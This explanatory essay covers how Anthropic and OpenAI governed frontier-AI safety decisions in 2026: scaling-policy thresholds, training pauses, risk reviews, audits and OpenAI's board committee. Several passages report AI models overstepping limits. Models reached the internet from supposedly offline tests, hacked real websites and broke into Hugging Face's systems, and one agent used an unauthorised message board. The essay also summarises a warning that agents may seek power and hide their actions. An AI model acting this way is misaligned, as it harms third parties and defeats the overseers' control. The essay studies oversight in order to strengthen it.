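On November 19, the Swedish news site Techkoll relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy just before its stock market debut (*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026). This part was almost certainly the automated research threshold, which Anthropic had declared met nine days earlier.

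*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Nicholas Zinner, 2026) traces the declaration through three versions of Anthropic's prospectus. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a daily news briefing, reported that the company also warned it might rewrite the policy. On November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had concluded that the model did not meet it. The two statements are compatible because version 3.4 of the policy counts expected acceleration. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's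 newsroom or on its policy page.

Outside evidence suggests the call was close. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publicly discussing some material, including forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't check the basis of the November decision.

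Declaring the threshold met triggers Anthropic's list of planned work but does not require the company to stop anything. It also bears on two rules that refer to "highly capable" models: the conditional promises to delay, and a requirement for outside review when a Risk Report on such a model is heavily redacted. It is unclear how these rules apply, because Anthropic based its declaration on a trend and has not named a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. On December 2, it still listed version 3.4 as the current policy.

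Anthropic's early, unconditional pledge was no longer in force when the company announced that it had reached the kind of capability for which it had doubted it could keep such a pledge. It had withdrawn the pledge nine months earlier.

### The November pause

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down. News reports described this in two ways. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) led with a delay in pretraining the next model and listed paused launches among the company's other voluntary measures. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model.

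The training delay is the better documented of the two. It lasts at least six weeks, from November to January, and is meant to give Anthropic time to protect its model weights (the files a thief would need to copy the model) and improve the model's alignment. Amodei described it as proactive, not a response to a security incident. Smaller-scale research continues. Amodei expects this research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

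Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These reassignments make the pause more believable because they are harder to undo in a week than a schedule change.

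Neither Lotz nor Nolan mentions a board vote or a clause of the Responsible Scaling Policy that required the delay. Anthropic's own plans under version 3.4 do not call for a delay, and neither of its two conditional promises to delay seems to explain this one. The first requires clear evidence that no rival is close behind, but Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second requires strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and neither Lotz nor Nolan mentions such evidence. The pause appears to have been a decision by Anthropic's leaders, whom the policy encourages to consider such delays but does not oblige to adopt them.

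They can end the pause in the same way. Anthropic will decide whether its progress by January is satisfactory, and may extend the pause if it is not. Ending the pause would not amend the policy, so the amendment rule would not require the board's approval. Ending it also would not be a breach that an employee could report.

An earlier pause had clearer conditions for ending. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks in late summer, after incidents that included its model Claude Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions during a test. Staff the company reassigned during that pause had to meet set security criteria before returning to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic wrote those criteria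 and judged whether its teams had met them, but a team that went back early would at least have broken a rule.

Both pauses count against the cynical view that a company will never slow down without a binding promise. They also show the value of discretion, since no threshold in the policy would have forced either pause, and a company that did only what its rules required might have kept training. The November pause did cost Anthropic, but perhaps less than the collective-action argument implies, as its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and investors may have liked the pause partly because it was short.

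Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. Outsiders can't predict which it will do. Under the old promise, Anthropic could openly go ahead with a model it couldn't make safe only if its leaders wanted to and the board approved a change to the rule. Now that pausing is discretionary, the leaders only have to change their minds, unless the board steps in on its own initiative. A new chief executive, a rival's launch or a bad quarter could each lead to that. Discretion adds protection when it supplements a firm rule, but since February Anthropic has relied on it instead of the rule.

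Amodei's essay proposes a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve future ones. Anthropic, acting alone, will try waiting 14 days. The difference is one measure of how much the lack of a common rule shortens the wait.

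## Internal risk review and who has the last word

Anthropic and OpenAI both have written procedures for reviewing a model's risks, and in both the staff advise and the executives decide.

### Anthropic's four steps

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly released model, and any internal model that could pose significant extra risks. That always includes models doing large-scale research on their own. Anthropic set out four steps:

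1. Experts inside the company assess the risks and draft the report. They describe how a model might cause a catastrophe, what the tests found and what safeguards exist, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.
2. Separate internal reviewers look for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company will develop or release.
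4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

In the last step, directors receive the reviewers' criticisms along with the finished report, which is a strength. But this happens after the decision, when the model may already be in use. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only if the case for going ahead rests largely on comparison with rivals' risks.

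Anthropic rehearsed the second step in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed the report under their own names, and Anthropic published their review alongside one by METR. Reviewers who sign a public document risk their reputations if they approve a weak argument. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to name its internal reviewers or publish what they write. However, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw a draft of the internal review when it assessed the February 2026 report.

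The third step seems to give the Responsible Scaling Officer a veto, since both officials have to approve the report, but the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. It describes the officer only as a designated member of staff and doesn't specify who appoints or can remove the officer, or whether the officer may also have commercial duties. If the chief executive can replace the officer, requiring both approvals protects against an honest mistake but not against a chief executive determined to go ahead.

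The officer's other jobs include interpreting the policy, checking major contracts against it, making sure the work has enough resources, and handling reports of breaches. Employees can take a complaint to an executive outside the officer's chain of command, and a complaint about the officer's own conduct must go to at least one director. The policy has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive.

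Many important decisions are also made between Risk Reports, because Anthropic does not publish one with each new model. When it releases a much more capable model, the policy requires a public analysis of the new risks, and the officer approves the relevant decisions, but the policy doesn't require all four steps for each release.

### What had changed by August 2026

The looser rule on internal feedback in version 3.4 weakens the second step, because all the feedback could now come from people who worked on the report or from their close colleagues. Anthropic described the April revision that introduced the rule as mostly clarification, and said it may use the feedback to improve the draft. That is a sensible use, and the executives and directors still receive the comments.

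Anthropic must also now brief the Trust regularly on model training, test results and safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used its new power to demand an outside review for the August report, and thinks it should next time.

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that it had let AI agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least this bad, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. This candour counts in the company's favour, although outsiders cannot check that the list is complete. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, similarly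 welcomed the new policy's Risk Reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

Two of the failures that came to light that summer are hard to catch by reviewing a document. In the first, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping someone build a biological weapon did not run on conversations with the company's contractors, about 133 million in all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap was therefore open in February 2026, when Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy.

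The second involved tests that should have had no internet connection. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents hacked real websites. The earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began going through its test records on July 23, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of a similar failure two days earlier. In a follow-up letter to the company, US Rep. Casar's office wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught these incidents, though that may be too harsh. A reviewer can check every argument in a draft and still not notice that a safeguard is off when everyone believes it is on.

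Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the August report. Claude shared Mowshowitz's concern that a company which knows what it will measure may end up training its models to do well on those measurements. This kind of review is useful because Claude can read a 186-page report quickly and still raise objections. But the report is about Claude models, so a hidden flaw in them could distort both the evidence and the review. For a version of this problem, Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the analysis behind risk assessments.

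### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Several teams at OpenAI produce the evidence for internal risk review. The company's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) describes a preparedness team that forecasts and measures dangerous capabilities, research teams that work to make models reliable and safe, and platform safety teams that monitor models after release and pass on what they learn.

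The evidence then goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of safety leaders from across the company. They judge how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are strong enough. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its protections. The company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions.

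This group has an advantage over Anthropic's second step because it is a standing body with a defined job. A chief executive who ignores it has to reject a formal recommendation, which is harder than setting aside a colleague's comments on a draft. But the group can only advise, while Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer at least has to sign. The group's members also work for the executives they advise.

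In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was writing a new version. OpenAI considered the original, written largely in December 2023, out of date for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company had also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

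The Next Web reported that, as of mid-August, OpenAI had not disclosed who decided to slow down. The advisory group may have recommended it, or the leaders may have acted on their own. Outsiders can't judge how much influence the group has without knowing which of these happened.

### The chief executive's conflicting duties

At both companies, the people who make the final decisions on safety also have to bring in money. A chief executive who orders another month of testing delays revenue from a new model, perhaps while a rival launches its own. Safeguards also have running costs, such as the extra computing OpenAI needs for monitoring.

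Chief executives also usually control the budgets and careers of the people who advise them. This control can influence the advice even without a threat, because employees can see which colleagues get promoted.

Their third advantage is that they control what the board hears. Anthropic's directors get the full report and the internal comments, which limits that control. But the executives still choose when to finish the report, and they send it with a decision they have already made. A director who wants to reverse the decision has to argue against two people who know the model much better. Directors who depend on a short presentation from management are in an even weaker position.

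There is a decent case for letting the chief executive decide anyway. Somebody has to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and the chief executive can also move engineers and computing power to fix a problem. A reviewer with a veto who loses nothing from delay might block too many safe models. OpenAI's pause in 2026, which was expensive, also gives some support to the current arrangement. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of both companies, thinks their release decisions so far seem good, given what they knew.

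He also expects either company to change its threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. The executives who want to release the model would judge whether it seems harmless. This may not matter much while their judgment is good, but if it gets worse, the staff below them have no authority to insist on keeping to the threshold.

### How other companies compare

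It is often harder to tell who has the last word at other companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. According to Mowshowitz, Elon Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. Mowshowitz called this "bonkers crazy". If Musk's description is accurate, reviewing xAI's models may be nobody's main job.

The best systematic comparison is by Stelling and colleagues, most of whom are at the nonprofit SaferAI. They scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations, reasons and a suggested improvement. They also calculated a best-practice ceiling, which is the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

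| Part of the framework | Median score | Best-practice ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, which covers who decides, who can challenge the decision and who checks the process. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance practices from older industries but may still have to develop ways of analysing AI risks. If so, the low governance scores are easier to fix than the others, because fixing them doesn't require a research breakthrough.

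The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI got no credit. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

The scores cover only written commitments and don't measure how good those commitments are. Anthropic's 75%, for instance, does not show that its officer could defy the chief executive. The researchers also acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. The criteria come from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, so a reader who disagrees with that benchmark will also disagree with the scores.

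The study also predates the 2026 revisions. It is hard to guess how Anthropic would score now, because it has added Risk Reports and given the Trust more power but also dropped the requirement for separate internal reviewers.

### The warning before the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had a warning in late May 2026, about six weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. An internal team saw an AI agent reach the internet and use an improvised message board, neither of which the company had allowed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who later handled the problem did not know that the message board existed or understand its significance.

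On July 4, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, fixed the problems they knew about and rebuilt the service. The tests then resumed, and the agents were online again by July 8. They got into Hugging Face's systems on July 11, but OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise an alert until July 19.

As at Boeing, employees noticed the danger, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it reached the Safety Advisory Group either. The executives and the board had the power to stop the tests, but they needed to know about the problem to use it. Reporting was the single point of failure here. A second route for the warning, such as a rule that any unauthorised internet access be reported directly to the head of security, might have been enough to stop the tests in time.

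The harm also happened during the review. OpenAI was testing what its models could do and what safeguards they would need, and it had deliberately reduced the safeguards for these tests. A procedure that starts with test results and ends with an executive decision does not protect anyone while the tests are running.

OpenAI later ran its monitoring system on records of the incident and concluded that, had the system been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test with hindsight and had improved the system in the meantime, but there was clearly a gap in coverage.

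The company has since written clearer rules on when staff must pass on a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe automated alerts, the staff on duty are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, a fairly junior employee can pause a run without first persuading an executive that the danger is real. The rule only helps with problems that the monitors detect. If an employee notices something odd, as happened in May, the company still depends on that employee to report it and on a manager to take it seriously.

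### Reorganised safety teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams several times. In 2024 it dissolved Superalignment, which researched how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who ran the team until he quit that year, told the Financial Times that the company was ignoring safety in favour of "building shiny products", according to The Next Web. OpenAI later dissolved its AGI readiness team, and in February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which promoted the company's stated mission to employees and the public.

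Superalignment and Mission Alignment did not approve new models, so closing them did not directly remove a safety check. Losing Superalignment may have done more harm in the long run, because reviewers can only recommend safeguards that somebody has invented.

The Preparedness team's job was to assess whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways of containing them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", but the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

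According to both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risk areas. This puts the analysis closer to the engineers who can act on it, but each leader might find the risk in their own area acceptable when the combined risk is not. A model that is fairly good at both hacking and improving itself could be more dangerous than either assessment suggests. If OpenAI's description is right, Jain is mainly responsible for noticing such combinations.

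Turnover is a more definite problem. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness in December 2025. In February the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, and about five months later he moved to a narrower job studying AI that improves itself. Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety, left in July, when OpenAI moved safety work back into its research division. The company changed the people in two of its most important safety posts around the time of its worst known safety incident. New leaders need time to learn where a review process is weak and to gain enough standing to oppose a launch.

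OpenAI's commercial plans could have contributed to the changes. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and called the reorganisation streamlining. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to cut back on "side quests", though there is no direct evidence that he meant safety work. In August, soon after the reorganisation, OpenAI reported that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold, and it slowed the model's development. The remaining staff could evidently still produce a finding that was bad for business. But the company was under intense scrutiny that month, so its response is weak evidence of how it would treat such a finding under less scrutiny.

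### The case for internal audit

Internal audit is meant to give the board a source of information that management doesn't control. The practice dates to the 1930s and is now standard at listed companies, banks and public institutions. Jonas Schuett argued in 2024 that AI developers should adopt it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out what this would involve.

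A chief audit executive identifies the company's main risks and proposes a plan of audits, which the board approves. The auditors then interview staff, read internal records and test whether controls work, and report what they find to the board. They can do this at three levels:

- At the model level, they check whether tests for dangerous abilities are valid and whether filters stop harmful answers. This gives the most direct evidence, but it requires scarce experts and can hold up a release, and the results go out of date quickly.
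- At the system level, they check security, access controls, monitoring and the response to incidents. Ordinary computer auditors already have many of the necessary skills.
- At the governance level, they check who can approve a release, how warnings move up the company and who can override them. This is the cheapest kind of audit, and its results stay valid the longest.

The failures of 2026 are a good reason to start with the system level. Anthropic's filters did not cover its contractors, and OpenAI's monitors did not cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. Both companies had safeguards they trusted, but those safeguards weren't running everywhere they were needed. An auditor could find such gaps without understanding how a model thinks, by listing every place where people or programs use the models and checking which safeguards are on in each. A governance audit could check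 warnings in a similar way, for example by tracing a few old ones to see how far they got.

It is hard to decide how often to audit. AI companies put out a major release roughly every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, so about three releases would go by between annual audits. Anthropic's eleven-month gap could have begun and ended between two such audits. More frequent audits would catch more, but they would take time from the safety staff who also test the models. Gomez and colleagues suggest different schedules for different kinds of audit, which seems sensible, since rules about who approves a release change less often than the models do.

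Auditors learn most from technical records and code, but each additional person with access to these increases the risk that secrets leak. A company can limit this risk by using its own employees as auditors, but their careers depend on the company. Outside firms are more independent in that respect, though they want their contracts renewed. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with an internal audit chief who brings in outside specialists and gives each of them access only to what they need.

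The greatest danger is that management captures the auditors. Executives could keep the audit team small or delay answering its requests for information. They could also steer it toward checking paperwork, so that the board learns only that everyone signed the right forms. Schuett raised the problem of keeping auditors independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders. A rule that only the board can hire, pay or dismiss the audit chief would help, although a board that usually defers to the founder might defer on this too.

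Anthropic already has parts of such a system. An outside party checks its procedures every year, and the company regularly reviews how it is carrying out its policy. But the policy doesn't specify who does the internal review or require them to report to the board. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI may lead companies to do more, since signatories must make the board or an equivalent body responsible for checking that their risk management is adequate, though they can choose how.

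Even a well-run audit team cannot stop a release. It can tell directors that a safeguard is missing or that an executive dismissed a warning, but the directors must then decide whether to confront the chief executive.

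## What a board can do: the case of OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was back in charge, and most of the directors had lost their seats.

A board needs four things to act as a check on management:

- information about a danger while there is still time to act on it;
- enough expertise to judge that information;
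- the legal power to stop a project or replace the person running it;
- the ability to survive using that power, so that its decision holds and the company carries on under its control.

Even a well-informed board with full legal power can only complain if it cannot make its decisions stick.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive even if investors objected. Investors in a typical startup, by contrast, get board seats and a say in who runs the company, as Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*.

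The board had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who did not take part in the meeting. That left Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday, November 17, the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that it had lost confidence in him. It also removed Brockman as chairman but wanted him to stay on as president. He quit the same day. By Brockman's account, the only manager who knew in advance was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board made interim chief executive.

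By Saturday, reporters were hearing that the board wanted both men back, under pressure from investors and employees. On Sunday the board instead named another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming service Twitch. On Monday Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there.

The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter to the board. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs, unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. They called the directors incompetent and rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe. Murati, whom the board had put in charge three days earlier, also signed the letter.

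On Wednesday Altman and Brockman got their jobs back. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four old directors who stayed. Neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat, which was a concession to the old directors, but Altman later rejoined the board.

### What the directors had not been told

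The public learned more about the directors' reasons in spring 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk went to trial. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, wanted to undo the company's conversion to a for-profit business. According to a Sarkari Forms news article, McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of a model called GPT-4 Turbo and had fostered a "culture of lying". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had weighed his concerns about Altman for about a year before the dismissal. Altman acknowledged on the stand that he had heard people call him deceptive.

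Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. The lawyer asked Schizer, a governance expert, to assume that this was true, and Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Such a false statement would defeat two checks at once, because the reviewers would not examine the model and the directors would have no reason to ask for their findings.

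Rosie Campbell, a former employee who worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, testified that another model had reached users without a review. According to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026), she said Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Campbell was not a director, so her account is better evidence that the review came too late than of what the board knew. It also shows how a business partner can bypass a safety check. If OpenAI's reviewers could not keep Microsoft from using the model, their approval protected only the users OpenAI served itself.

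The trial did not settle whether Altman had misled the board. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. The testimony is sworn, but much of it comes from people who had fallen out with Altman.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. It found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

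These findings can be reconciled with the directors' account. Directors cannot judge whether the company's products are safe if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them. A breakdown in trust can therefore be a safety problem even when no particular model is dangerous.

### Bad execution or unusable power?

One explanation for the failure is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. They gave a short, vague reason and added little when employees pressed them. They also appointed two interim chief executives in three days. A board with a written record of specific false statements, a successor who was committed to staying, and a plan for talking to Microsoft might have done better.

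The other explanation is that no amount of preparation would have been enough. OpenAI depended on a few hundred people who could all leave within a week, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. If they had left, the nonprofit would have kept legal control of a company with about 30 employees, while the rest built similar models at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. Sarkari Forms quotes a witness who had understood at the time that Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating. Employees could believe this without thinking the directors were wrong about him.

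Both explanations are partly right. The board did not need to persuade everyone, and a fuller account of its reasons might have persuaded a few hundred employees to stay. But to prepare properly, it would have had to ask senior managers and perhaps Microsoft for support, and any of them could have refused or warned Altman. Even a well-run dismissal would have depended on people who had no formal vote, so the board had much less power in practice than it did legally.

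Dismissing a chief executive is also a clumsy way to deal with an unsafe model. A board that can delay the model can avoid a dispute over who runs the company, and employees have much less reason to revolt over a few weeks' delay than over the loss of a popular leader. OpenAI's next attempt at board oversight relied mainly on the power to delay models.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The new board set up a Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024. Its first members were four directors, including Altman, and five senior employees, such as the chief scientist and the head of preparedness (OpenAI, 2024). Six of the nine members therefore worked for the company they were supposed to examine, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

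The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety procedures. OpenAI then made it an independent oversight committee, and Altman left, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair and was the only AI researcher on the committee. The other members were D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

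The committee covers more than catastrophic risks. Kolter told the Associated Press that it deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", and the article, published by Fortune (2025), gives the example of a chatbot that harms people's mental health. This broad scope gives the committee a reason to look at ordinary products, but it is a lot for four part-time directors to cover.

OpenAI's own descriptions of the committee's powers have changed as follows:

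| Date | The committee's role, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Makes recommendations to the full board |
| September 2024 | Oversees model launches "along with the full board", and can delay a release until safety concerns are addressed |
| October 2025 | Stays with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and "will continue its current role" |
| May 2026 | Also receives important changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, "for oversight" |
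| September 2026 | Provides governance over safety and security practices across OpenAI |

These documents give the committee no new power over releases in 2026. The last important change came in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure on conditions that included a contractual right for the committee to approve or block the company's safety decisions. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024) had left unclear whether the committee could stop a release if the rest of the board disagreed, but the contract appears to give the committee the final say.

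Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI has not published the contract. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates who monitor the restructuring, points out that OpenAI also has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security". OpenAI's public frameworks don't help much. The Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs releases. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so it predates the committee's contractual right.

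The committee is only partly independent of the company. After the restructuring, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also have a vote on the company's board. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sit on both boards. The company's charter requires its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety questions. That rule helps, but these three directors also help run the business and know what a delay would cost it.

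### Delays on the record

The committee has delayed releases. Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. According to Kolter, nobody at the company pushed back.

The chair's sworn testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever it is sent. The committee's requests for information also suggest that its members read what they receive. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or over what danger. It is also unclear why management did not resist. Management may respect the committee, or the delays may have been too short to be worth an argument.

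Astra was a harder case. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It confirmed the rating on September 1 and released the model on September 3, announcing the release in its *Safety overview* (2026). These statements, and another on August 18, cover the pause in training, the evaluations and the new safeguards, but none mentions the committee, so they don't show what evidence it saw or whether it asked for changes. The committee's procedures called for company leaders to brief it before a launch this important. The release went ahead, so the committee evidently did not use its power to block Astra indefinitely.

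The committee had at least one good reason to ask for more time. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI was supposed to work out the safeguards for Critical models before it had one. Not For Private Gain notes that the company rated Astra Critical without having updated the framework, and argues that it was improvising the safeguards instead. OpenAI had announced in 2024 that the committee would approve its safety framework, so the committee would have been well within its role to insist on finished rules before the release. A possible defence is that the improvised safeguards were strong. OpenAI reports that in tests based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems, while an earlier model without its usual safeguards tried in 56% of cases.

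### Paul Christiano's appointment

On September 9, six days after the release, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He contributed to the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked on model testing for the US government, which he still advises. In his government role, he will recuse himself from anything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations to avoid a conflict of interest.

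In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano 2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective estimates.

Christiano argues that AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI researchers, at which point each improvement would produce more and better researchers. He thinks that within six months of full automation, the field could make more progress in algorithms than it has in nearly a decade. Meanwhile, companies train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. He sees recent incidents as evidence that this danger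 is more than theoretical. Faster progress would make it worse, because companies would have less time to solve a harder problem.

Christiano joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", including by slowing development when necessary. He did not intend joining to endorse OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the public to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The committee is hard to judge by that standard because OpenAI hasn't disclosed when or why the committee used its powers.

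Christiano's appointment improves the committee in two ways. It adds a second expert who can challenge management's technical arguments, and he has already said publicly that the company's efforts fall short. It also adds a second member who, like Kolter, is only an observer on the company's board and has no vote there. If nobody else has left, two of the committee's five members now answer only to the Foundation, but they still need one of the other three to win a majority vote.

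### If the chair leaves

Before September 2026, Kolter was close to being a single point of failure. If he had resigned, perhaps in the weeks before a major launch, the committee would have lost its only AI researcher and its only member without a vote on the company's board. The remaining members could still have blocked a release, but they would have depended more on management to interpret the test results.

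Christiano is now a backup for the chair. The agreements with the attorneys general require the chair to sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Christiano meets that requirement, so he is the obvious successor. Without him, the Foundation would have to recruit someone or find a director willing to give up a seat on the company's board. A replacement could meet the requirement and still be much less willing to object.

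### If management's evidence is incomplete

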